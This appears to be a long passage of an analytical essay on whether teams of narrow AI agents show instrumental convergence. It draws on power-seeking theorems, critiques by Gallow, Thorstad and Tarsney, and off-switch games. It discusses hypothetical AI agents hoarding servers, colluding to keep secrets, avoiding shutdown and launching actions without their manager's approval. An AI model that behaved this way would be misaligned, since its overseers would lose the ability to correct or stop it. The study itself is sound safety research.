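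Drexler accepts that convergent means appear in such a system. He calls them tropisms, a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth toward light. For example, services that disrupt their own operation risk being discarded, competition improves hardware and software, and AI systems acquire resources by providing something of value, or by theft and fraud. He observes that participants in the global economy already pursue all of Bostrom's convergent means. But he thinks that attributing a will to the whole system would be like attributing one to an ecosystem. He also considers it circular to argue that the system would turn itself into a willful agent in order to pursue these means, since it would need the will first.

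These tropisms are very close to what the strict version describes. Drexler is less worried because he expects the tasks at every level to have limits, including the tasks of choosing, funding and upgrading services. The spare-parts company doesn't meet this condition because its owners' target has no limit, even though its agents' tasks do. Drexler warned about something similar when he wrote that unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks.

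The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with part of the report in a summary he published in January 2019. He expected that, with enough data and computing power, a single system trained on a whole task would outperform a structured set of services, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He thought the services would come first and then gradually merge, and that people would lose the clear boundaries that let them see what knowledge each service had.

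In the discussion that followed, Shah described two limited services, a plan maker that thinks for an hour and a plan executor that carries out the next step. He first claimed that the combination would have no convergent instrumental goals. Another participant, Wei Dai, asked why such a service's plan for curing cancer couldn't include deceiving the people who might stop it. Shah withdrew the claim and said the instrumental goals would be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He still thought this made the problem easier, partly because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. An inspector of an AI organization should therefore read the documents in the shared folder as well as the agents' reasoning.

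Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected more broadly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He suspected that combining them would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world, and that this overseer might be dangerous if it pursued its own goals. Shah replied that the overseer could itself consist of limited services, and the two agreed that much depends on how far complex work can be broken down. Ngo's objection gives some reason to inspect an organization's orchestrator before its specialists. If the orchestrator does the long-term planning, the single-agent argument may be sufficient.

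AI development has since moved away from one of Drexler's assumptions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task. If one foundation model fills every role instead, the comparison with the race car fails, and the organization depends on each agent keeping to its narrow instructions.

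### Convergence from the number of agents

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short post from August 2026, derives convergence from a group's size and variety. Agents with different but compatible goals have a reason to work together on any subgoal that helps them all. The more agents there are and the more their goals differ, the more general a subgoal must be to help everyone. A large and varied group therefore shares only subgoals that are useful for almost anything, and these are the convergent means.

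A hypothetical example shows how the filtering works. Suppose a specific subgoal, such as a better map of delivery routes, has a 30% chance of being useful to any given agent, and a general one, such as administrator access to the shared computers, has a 95% chance. If the agents' needs are independent, the probability that the specific subgoal is useful to all of 5 agents is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. For the general one, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

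| | Suits all agents: specific | Suits all agents: general | Suits at least three quarters: specific | Suits at least three quarters: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0.2% | 77% | 3% | 98% |
| 20 agents | practically 0 | 36% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |

With 20 agents, even the general subgoal suits everyone only 36% of the time, and with 100 agents less than 1% of the time, so a large group that had to be unanimous would usually agree on nothing. The argument works much better with coalitions. As the group grows, the share of agents that benefit settles near 95% for administrator access and near 30% for the map, so a coalition of three quarters becomes almost certain for the first and almost impossible for the second. The post similarly argues, without numbers, that large coalitions will form around ambitious general subgoals when the whole group can't agree, provided that working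 together brings more than proportional returns.

The author names two differences from the classic thesis. The first is that convergence increases with the number and variety of agents, rather than with how far ahead an agent's goal reaches and how rationally the agent pursues it. The second is that groups may prefer different means. A sum of 1,000 divided among 20 agents leaves 50 for each, but all 20 can use the same administrator password without leaving less for the others, so a coalition may find passwords more attractive than money. Groups should also want better ways to communicate and organize. The author concedes that a good theory of group agency might account for both differences within the classic thesis, and that one version of the idea is trivial while another is empirically false.

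A subgoal can be useful to many agents without their pursuing it together. To pursue it together, one agent has to notice that administrator access would help the others and propose asking for it, and that agent is then no longer working only on its own task. The post therefore supports the weak version better than the strict one. Narrow agents could produce part of the same result if each asked for the access separately, for its own work, but they wouldn't be a coalition. It is also a strong assumption that goals don't conflict when agents share a budget.

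Drexler argued that successful collusion becomes less likely as the number and diversity of the agents increase. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but he was thinking of AI systems that deceive people, where a single honest critic can expose the rest. If each of 20 agents independently keeps the secret with probability 0.95, the secret survives 36% of the time, and a coalition of three quarters of the agents fails because any of the others can expose it. So having more agents makes a conspiracy harder, but it doesn't stop most of them from openly pooling their passwords.

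This protection also depends on the agents deciding independently. Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier includes similar agents, repeated decisions and actions that everyone can observe. An AI organization that runs one foundation model in every role and keeps a shared message log could easily meet all three. Twenty copies of the same model may tend to make the same choice about whether to keep a secret, so the chance that all of them keep it could be much closer to 95% than to 36%.

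### Three tests

Investigators could compare these explanations by changing something and watching how an organization responds. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that can go left or right on slippery ice and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, provided it can learn about the change. If it has already settled on its rule and doesn't know about the change, its failure to adapt isn't evidence that it doesn't want cheese.

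**Does any agent's reasoning aim at resources or survival for its own use?** Investigators can read the agents' reasoning and messages, then test whether an agent still seeks a resource after learning that it won't help with its work. For example, they could tell the buying agent that another server wouldn't help with any of its tasks. If it keeps trying to get one, it is probably seeking servers for some other reason, which favors the weak version. They should also run the agent alone, because if it still behaves this way, it has an ordinary single-agent problem. Finding no such aim fits the strict version but doesn't establish it, since written reasoning may leave things out.

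**Does the pattern continue with new agents?** The owners could replace all the agents with fresh copies and clear the shared memory, then try again with another developer's model. If the company still hoards servers after both changes, the cause is probably the roles, the rules or the metric. The strict version predicts this result, but so does a weak version in which the role gives each new agent the same aim, so the investigators would still have to check the new agents' reasoning. If the hoarding stops once the memory is cleared, the old agents had probably learned it from each other. If it stops only with the other model, the original model's training is a likelier cause. Keeping the old message log would make this a poor experiment, because the new agents might learn to hoard from it.

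**Does the pattern change when the metric changes?** This test needs two changes. If the owners switch from parts shipped to repairs booked, also without a ceiling, the convergence thesis predicts that the company will keep acquiring servers, because they help with both. If the owners switch to a metric that extra servers can't improve, the company should stop buying them and let the surplus go. Some may stay only because nobody removed them, like the servers left over from the repair backlog, which the company had originally bought as a means. The owners must also leave the steering process running and give it time to respond.

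| Agents' own aims | After replacement of the agents | After a switch to a metric that the means can't improve | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task | Pattern continues | Pattern fades | Strict version |
| None beyond the task | Pattern continues | Pattern continues | Side effect of routine duties |
| Resources or survival, only in the group | Pattern returns in the same roles | Depends on the aim | Weak version, through the role |
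| Resources or survival, only in the group | Pattern stops once the memory is empty | Depends on the aim | Weak version, through contact |
| Resources or survival, even when alone | Pattern stops with a different model | Depends on the aim | Single-agent problem |

Real results would be less clear-cut. A company might release 60% of its surplus servers after the metric changes and keep the rest. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes Kenton and colleagues for treating agency as yes-or-no and proposes a continuous measure, based on how well assuming that a system pursues a goal predicts its behavior. It also objects that their method can give different verdicts on essentially the same causal model, depending on how someone draws it. Both criticisms matter for organizations. A company may seem to adapt well if the investigator counts its owners as part of it, but seem to be only a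 set of fixed routines if the investigator leaves them out, so anyone who reports such a test should state where they drew the boundary.

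## What theorems about power-seeking say about teams

The coherence dilemma assumed that theorems about power-seeking would apply to any company that acts on a plan. The best-known of these theorems shows that, in many environments, at least as many possible goals favor staying in operation as favor shutting down, and usually more do. This count doesn't depend on how many agents carry out the decisions, so the theorem can cover a team. But the theorem is about decisions that serve a goal, and narrow agents can keep a company running even if no one chose to keep it running in order to serve a goal.

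### Decision processes and power

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

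Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state s, they take the best total it could earn from there and average this over many reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total reward from s onward. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

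Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two rewards, 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

### Why most goals count against shutdown

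Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, and can stay in either state. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the room's states makes entering the room the best choice. The same swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favor the room as favor shutdown.

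Turner and colleagues prove this for a large class of decision processes. Their proof requires that the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabeled copy of those open after the other, and that the agent have no other way to reach the states involved. Shutdown is usually the action that leaves fewer futures open, because it leads to a single state the agent can't leave. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, only the states where it can end up matter, and optimal policies tend to head for the larger group of them.

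"Most" here means most reshuffled versions of a reward function, not most of the reward functions developers are likely to choose. The theorem covers options and shutdown more directly than resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1.

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision-maker is retargetable from one outcome to a group of others if, whenever its settings lead it to the first outcome, rearranging those settings leads it to one of the group instead. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the group as to the first outcome.

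One example is a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when a ghost kills the player or the player eats a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a player that maximizes value survives in four of the six cases. The player doesn't have to maximize value to survive in most cases. If a dial with six settings controls its behavior and only the first setting leads to death, it survives on the other five. But a player that runs into the ghost on every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

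Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. In an AI organization, the owners' instructions and budgets can serve the same function as training. A company whose agents adopt a new metric as soon as the owners announce it is close to retargetable, while a company of fixed scripts is not, because a new metric doesn't change its behavior. Their theorem therefore applies best to the companies that owners can redirect most easily, which are also the most useful ones.

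### From one policy to a joint policy

When several agents act at once, their combined actions can be treated as a single joint action. If the agents all see the complete state and share one metric, the team's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, with a joint policy in place of a single agent's policy. Turner and colleagues' theorem then applies unchanged, so for most reshuffled versions of the metric, the best joint policy avoids shutdown, regardless of the individual agents' knowledge or goals.

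For example, joint training might leave one agent with the rule "in state 7, renew the lease" and another with the rule "in state 7, pay the bill". Neither rule mentions the company's survival, but following both ensures it. This is probably the best formal support for the strict version, since power-seeking can be a property of the joint policy even when no agent aims for power.

The theorem doesn't show how a team would come to have such a policy. Joint training or selection among many companies could produce it. An orchestrator could also work it out and give each agent its rule, but then the single-agent argument would apply again.

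### An example with four end states

Suppose the spare-parts company's lease and electricity bill are due in the same week. Agent A can renew the lease and agent B can pay the bill. If both do so, agent C picks one of three permanent futures for the company: selling parts, repairing machines or renting them out. If either doesn't, the company closes for good. Each of the four end states has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the lease and the bill cost next to nothing.

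If the agents know the value of every end state and aim for the best one, they keep the company running with probability 3/4, because each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best and only one is shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives the same three-to-one ratio, since shutdown can swap values with any of the other three states.

Now suppose the owners reward A simply for renewing leases and B for paying bills. The company always keeps running, even in the quarter of cases where closing would be best.

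| End states besides shutdown | Runs on if the agents aim for the best state | Runs on if A and B just do their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |

A and B would keep the company open even if doing so led to just one end state, or to none worth having. Someone who saw only that the company always stays open could mistake their behavior for very strong convergence. The team even formally counts as retargetable from shutdown to running, because the definition only constrains settings that lead to shutdown, and no setting does. The theorem's conclusion is therefore true of this team but doesn't explain its behavior.

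Instrumental convergence might still explain why the jobs exist. Suppose an owner has to write the instructions before learning any of the values. "Always renew and pay" leads to an average value of 0.75, because C then picks the best of three states, while "always let it close" leads to 0.5. An owner who chose the first instruction for its higher average chose it because it helps with many possible goals, which is instrumental convergence in the owner's reasoning. An owner who copied the instructions from another firm's template had no such reason. Two companies could therefore behave identically but have different explanations, and we would have to find out how each got its rules to know which explanation applies.

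Feedback from the metric would do little to correct the habit. A team that always picks the best of the four states averages 0.8, only 0.05 more than the team that never closes. Closing is best only a quarter of the time, and then it beats the next-best state by 0.2 on average. An owner with noisy sales figures could easily miss the difference.

### What changes when agents know different things or want different things

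The advantage of staying open depends on being able to choose well afterward. If nobody can tell which of the three futures is best, C has to guess, and the company averages 0.5 whether it closes or not. Even a small lease payment would then make closing the better choice. An organization can have many options and gain nothing from them because the agents who choose can't tell which is best.

The effect is milder when the information exists but is spread over several agents. Suppose A knows only the value of shutdown, B knows only the value of the best alternative, and they can't talk. They do best if A renews when shutdown is worth less than about 0.78 and B pays when the alternative is worth more than about 0.39. The company then stays open about 73% of the time, close to the 75% with full information, but it wrongly closes in about 8% of cases and wrongly stays open in about 6%. The tendency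 persists in this example, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, because the theorem assumes a policy that can respond to the whole state.

Local metrics can remove the tendency. If the owners judge A only by how little it spends, A never renews the lease and the company always closes, however valuable the three futures are. C's metric matters too. If A wants the best outcome by its own standard but knows that C will choose by an unrelated one, A compares shutdown with what is to A a single random state, and prefers to renew only half the time. The other options give A no reason to keep the company open unless it can expect C to choose among them in a way A likes.

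Poor coordination makes a company fragile if staying open needs every agent, but the company can still be hard to stop if it needs only one. If A and B each forget their task one time in ten, independently, the company stays open 81% of the time. With ten such tasks, all necessary, it stays open only 35% of the time. But if either of two maintenance agents can restore the company alone, and each independently fails one time in ten, restoration works 99% of the time.

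The number of end states also doesn't predict how a team behaves when it acts at random. A and B have four joint actions, and only one keeps the company open. If they each flip a coin, the company closes three times out of four, even though it stays open in three of the four end states. Turner and Tadepalli's random Pac-Man player usually avoids death because it picks among endings. Agents in a team pick among actions instead, and most combinations of actions may lead to shutdown.

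### Useful means that nobody pays for

Philosophers have criticized the thesis behind these theorems as well as the theorems themselves. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help him with many aims, but he is unlikely to try to earn it, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that people have other values that hold them back. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others.

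This objection is weaker for teams of narrow agents. People usually don't pursue every useful means, partly because they want many different things, and dividing the work among narrow agents removes much of this restraint. The buying agent has no unrelated goals to weigh against another server, and if the owners charge the server to a common budget, the agent doesn't bear the cost either.

A plan that needs five agents requires messages and waiting time, and any one of the agents could cause it to fail. Gallow shows that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If this carries over to teams, it counts against ambitious joint plans, but not against a routine that each agent can carry out alone.

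### More options are not the same as survival

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, keep its own desires unchanged, and choose acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better thinking.

He uses Russian roulette to show that keeping later choices open can conflict with survival. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a 1/6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. In a game of at most ten rounds, Sia can plan to stop in any one of the rounds or to play them all, which makes eleven plans, ten of which begin by playing. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia plays the first round 91% of the time, even though the safe option guarantees survival.

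Gallow also shows that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A reader of the draft objected that almost all the best plans could still start with the same useful step, such as improving technology. The four-state example supports this objection, because each end state is equally likely to be the best, but three of the four require a renewed lease. Gallow replied that plans with more later choices are also less predictable, which counts against them, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

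Gallow's criticism is stronger for teams in two respects. He considers keeping one's desires unchanged the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but no agent in the spare-parts company protects its target. Also, a company that prefers more options may grow in ways that endanger it, for example by borrowing heavily to enter five new markets. Expansion would then be weak evidence of whether an organization resists closure.

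Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that survival gives an agent power. In one of his definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. By doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually have the same effect on the world as a dead one, but it can also do other things. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival.

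This reasoning requires that a surviving agent can still do nothing. A company often can't, because doing nothing requires someone to stop all its agents. In the four-state example, a company that has renewed its lease and paid its bill can no longer reach shutdown, so staying open doesn't give it everything that closing would. A single agent with its own off button would fit Tarsney's comparison much better than a team that nobody inside can halt.

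Tarsney's doubts about prediction rest on a proof that no ranking of situations by power can be complete and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can get one of two kinds of influence:

- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each.
- It can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each.

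An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster does better with the first, because it can then be sure of avoiding it, while the second leaves a 1/6 risk. An agent that wants one particular success does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

The difficulty is smaller for a company whose metric is public, since an investigator can check which resources raise it. But the difficulty still limits how similar companies with different metrics should become. A company whose owners judge it by its worst week may build up reserves, while one judged by its best week may spend everything on a gamble.

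Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less so in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Most AI organizations would have competitors, suppliers and regulators, so this weakens the group argument if the organization has to seek power openly. It applies less to a company that routinely pays its bills and restarts its servers, because nobody opposes the company until its owners want to close it.

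### Does the count say anything about real metrics?

Thorstad's sharpest objection is to counting states. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so one could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as another way of being shut down. But then the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that agents would avoid ordinary shutdown loses its basis too.

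The four-state example has the same problem. The closed state can be split into ten, according to who rents the empty building, without changing anything about the company. If each state then gets an independent random value, the best state is a closed one with probability 10/13, or about 77%.

When a team has a known metric, such as parts shipped, that metric determines how to describe the states. A closed company ships no parts, whoever rents its building, so all ten versions of the closed company score zero. This weakens the objection, but it also makes the theorem unnecessary, because a company plainly has to stay open to ship parts. Agents that just do their jobs aren't affected either way. They have no instructions to go to Dreamland, so they would keep renewing the lease.

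Thorstad also argues that reshuffling an agent's goals does little to help predict what it will do, because the agent acts on the values it actually has. He would help an old lady across the street, and listing the crimes he could commit against her instead doesn't make him more likely to commit one. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Designers choose goals with some care, he argues, and one would have to show that they can't choose well enough.

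This objection is weaker for organizations than it first seems. Owners do change metrics, and metrics differ between companies, so the variety of goals is partly real. It isn't random, but it probably favors staying open even more than the theorem's count does, because owners reward revenue, output or growth, and hardly anyone pays a company for being closed. This supports premise 2 of the group argument better than any count of reshuffled goals, though it is an observation about business and not a theorem. It also means designers could do much to fix the problem, for example by using metrics that give full marks for closing down when the work is done.

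### From staying open to taking resources and doing harm

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems succeed, they prove too little to support an argument for catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would support such an argument, and showing that agents would avoid shutdown falls well short of establishing it. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent could seek more of it in order to save the whales.

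The objection hardly affects the claim about AI organizations, because that claim doesn't predict a catastrophe. But it does apply to arguments that use the theorem to show that a team will acquire resources, which is still a conjecture.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. Thorstad describes it as a universe of separate regions, in which an agent adds up the value of each region and moves resources between them. The agent will take the resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. He adds that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, and the agent would then move resources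 into it.

This model describes an ordinary situation when agents have local metrics, because every agent in a company is indifferent to whatever its own metric leaves out. If the owners judge the delivery agent only by speed, it may take over computing capacity that the support agent needs, even if neither is hostile. But this only moves capacity from one agent to another, so the company as a whole may have no more than before. The model therefore better explains why narrow agents would compete for resources inside a company than why the company would take more from outside.

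Tarsney raises the same issue when he asks whether one agent's power must come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends so agreeable that they will accept any pizza topping one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. AI agents that readily follow each other's suggestions could be similar. A single careless message might then redirect the whole organization, even though no agent had sought influence.

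Thorstad's last argument is that one can't simply assume highly capable agents will lack moral understanding, as many of the theorems do. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would infect all living people with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

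One exchange with one model is weak evidence, but the larger problem for teams is that Thorstad put the whole plan in a single question. An agent that only books laboratory space or orders syringes never sees such a question, and neither did the coders in Shen and colleagues' software teams. Even if agents have the moral understanding that the theorems leave out, a division of labor may keep them from using it.

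One advantage of teams here is that several agents can object. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of noticing that something is wrong, at least one will notice 65% of the time. In the four-state example, either A or B could close the company alone by refusing to act. But as with collusion, the advantage shrinks if all the agents are copies of one model.

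## Whether a group of agents that each accept shutdown will accept it together

The theorems about power-seeking leave out the person who decides whether to switch a system off. Game theory models include that person, and they can show whether agents that would each accept shutdown alone still accept it when they work together. In some of these models the agents don't, even though they all want what is best for the same person. The result depends largely on how often that person makes mistakes.

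### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

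Suppose the spare-parts company's sales agent wants to email a discount offer to every customer. It estimates a 70% chance that the offer earns the owner 10 and a 30% chance that it costs the owner 10. Sending the offer at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the agent waits, and the owner can tell good offers from bad ones, the owner will approve the offer only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

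The agent gains by waiting for the owner's decision because that decision depends on whether the proposed action is good. If only something unrelated to the action, such as lightning, could switch the agent off, it would have no reason to leave itself open to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

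An owner who decides wrongly one time in ten lowers the value of waiting from 7 to 6. The agent stops waiting once the owner is wrong more than 30% of the time, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it sent the offer without asking. An agent that is certain gains nothing from waiting and loses value whenever the owner makes a mistake. Not waiting can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

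The conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), warns designers against simply making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use. The paper also notes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot that could learn what the human wants in another way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

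### From one agent to a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that, at the extreme, the robot in the off-switch game could stand for all AI systems together. This assumes that a group of agents that each accept shutdown behaves like a single agent that accepts it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that such a group may not behave this way.

They assume that the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 1, an action worth 1 gets approval 73% of the time, and an action that loses 1 still gets it 27% of the time. As β approaches 0, the human is always right, and for very large β the human might as well flip a coin. If the agent's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when

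|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Waiting helps when the human stops a harmful action and hurts when the human stops a useful one. For an action the agent expects to be useful, the two effects balance when μ equals σ²/(2β).

| Expected value μ | Uncertainty σ | Human error β | Limit σ²/(2β) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Act |
| −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Switch itself off |
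| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | Act |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | Act |

An awkward consequence of the fourth row is that an agent may stop asking because thorough research has made it less uncertain about its proposal.

Agrawal and colleagues then let several agents choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. They call an agent individually corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as its other options when all the other agents are off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomized choices, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options.

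This definition is demanding because a single bad equilibrium makes the group incorrigible, even if the agents would probably never end up in it. A group can also fail to meet the definition because an agent prefers to switch itself off, which is not what people fear from an AI that escapes control.

### Two countries in a crisis

Agrawal and colleagues opened an earlier version of the paper with a crisis between two countries. Each country has an AI system that watches for cyberattacks, and both systems discover a dangerous weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each can respond at once or wait for its own government. The payoffs are the same for both:

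| One system's payoff | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4, so each system is individually corrigible. If both wait, the governments coordinate and each side gets 6, so neither system gains by acting alone. But if one system expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, although each side gets half of what it would get if both waited.

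The bad equilibrium isn't very attractive in this table. If a system thinks the other will wait with probability q and otherwise act, waiting is worth 2 + 4q and acting is worth 3 + q, so the system should wait if q is more than one third. Acting is the better choice only if the system thinks the probability that the other will act is more than two thirds. Developers who plan for the worst from a rival country might well build in that assumption, but one team of agents has less reason to make it about another team in the same company.

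The two systems also answer to rival governments, whereas an AI organization usually has one owner. Agrawal and colleagues note that the example illustrates the idea but isn't a direct case of their model, in which everyone shares the same payoff. A company's owners could still create a similar rivalry by judging two sales agents on their separate sales and giving them a single discount budget. If one agent waited for approval, the other might spend the budget first.

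### Two advertising campaigns in one firm

The published paper replaces the crisis with an example from a single firm. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign for good. If both campaigns run, they share a fixed budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1.

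The table gives what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate before agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent had scrapped its campaign, the other would ask the manager rather than launch, though only by a margin of 0.49 to 0.48. If both ask, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can rule that out by launching its own campaign, which raises its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 still prefers to launch, because asking would lower its estimate from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is the only equilibrium without randomized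 choices, and both agents consider it worse than both asking.

Neither agent here wants power or survival, and both want the firm to make money. They bypass the manager because each distrusts the other's campaign and doesn't trust the manager to reject it.

### Which combinations break corrigibility

Whether the problem arises depends on how the agents' actions combine. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are individually corrigible are also corrigible as a group. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents and any beliefs for which the expected values exist. Two campaigns with separate budgets and customers would meet this condition. The other agent's action adds the same amount to the value of launching, asking and scrapping, so it doesn't affect which one an agent chooses.

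In other cases, each agent has to consider what its action adds once the other has acted. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent still prefers to wait exactly when this added value, rather than the value of its action alone, meets the condition for a single agent.

Suppose two campaigns have separate budgets but save 0.15 on printing if both launch. With σ = β = 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would ask first if it were alone. If the other agent launches, the first agent's launch adds 0.55, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so it launches too. Agents that expect between −0.5 and 0.35 would still ask. Agrawal and colleagues call the purely additive case "knife-edge", which is true of the general guarantee, but by their formula a small interaction only affects agents that were already close to the limit.

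The shared budget has a larger effect. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign would take 40% of the budget from agent 2's, which adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects a gain of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the limit is only 0.16, and agent 1 launches. Agent 2 launches too, because its expected gain is 0.576 and its limit is 0.36. Smaller disagreements can have the same result. If each agent expected its own campaign to earn m and the other to lose m, both launching would be an equilibrium for any m above 0.3. That threshold is well inside the range where each agent would ask if it were alone.

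Agents with other beliefs can fail in other ways. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' maps for the shared budget, every labeled failure involves an agent scrapping its own campaign, and none involves a launch without permission. They also report failures for several other rules, such as counting only the better or the worse of two actions, but leave those results for a longer version of the paper.

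### How much depends on the human

When the payoffs are known and the human manager never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than the other two choices, however the actions combine, because it leaves the most options and the manager can pick the best of them. Agrawal and colleagues present this as an idealized case without uncertainty. But the result holds for every possible set of payoffs, so it also holds on average for agents that don't know the payoffs. In their shared-payoff model, uncertainty can therefore break group corrigibility only if the manager also makes mistakes.

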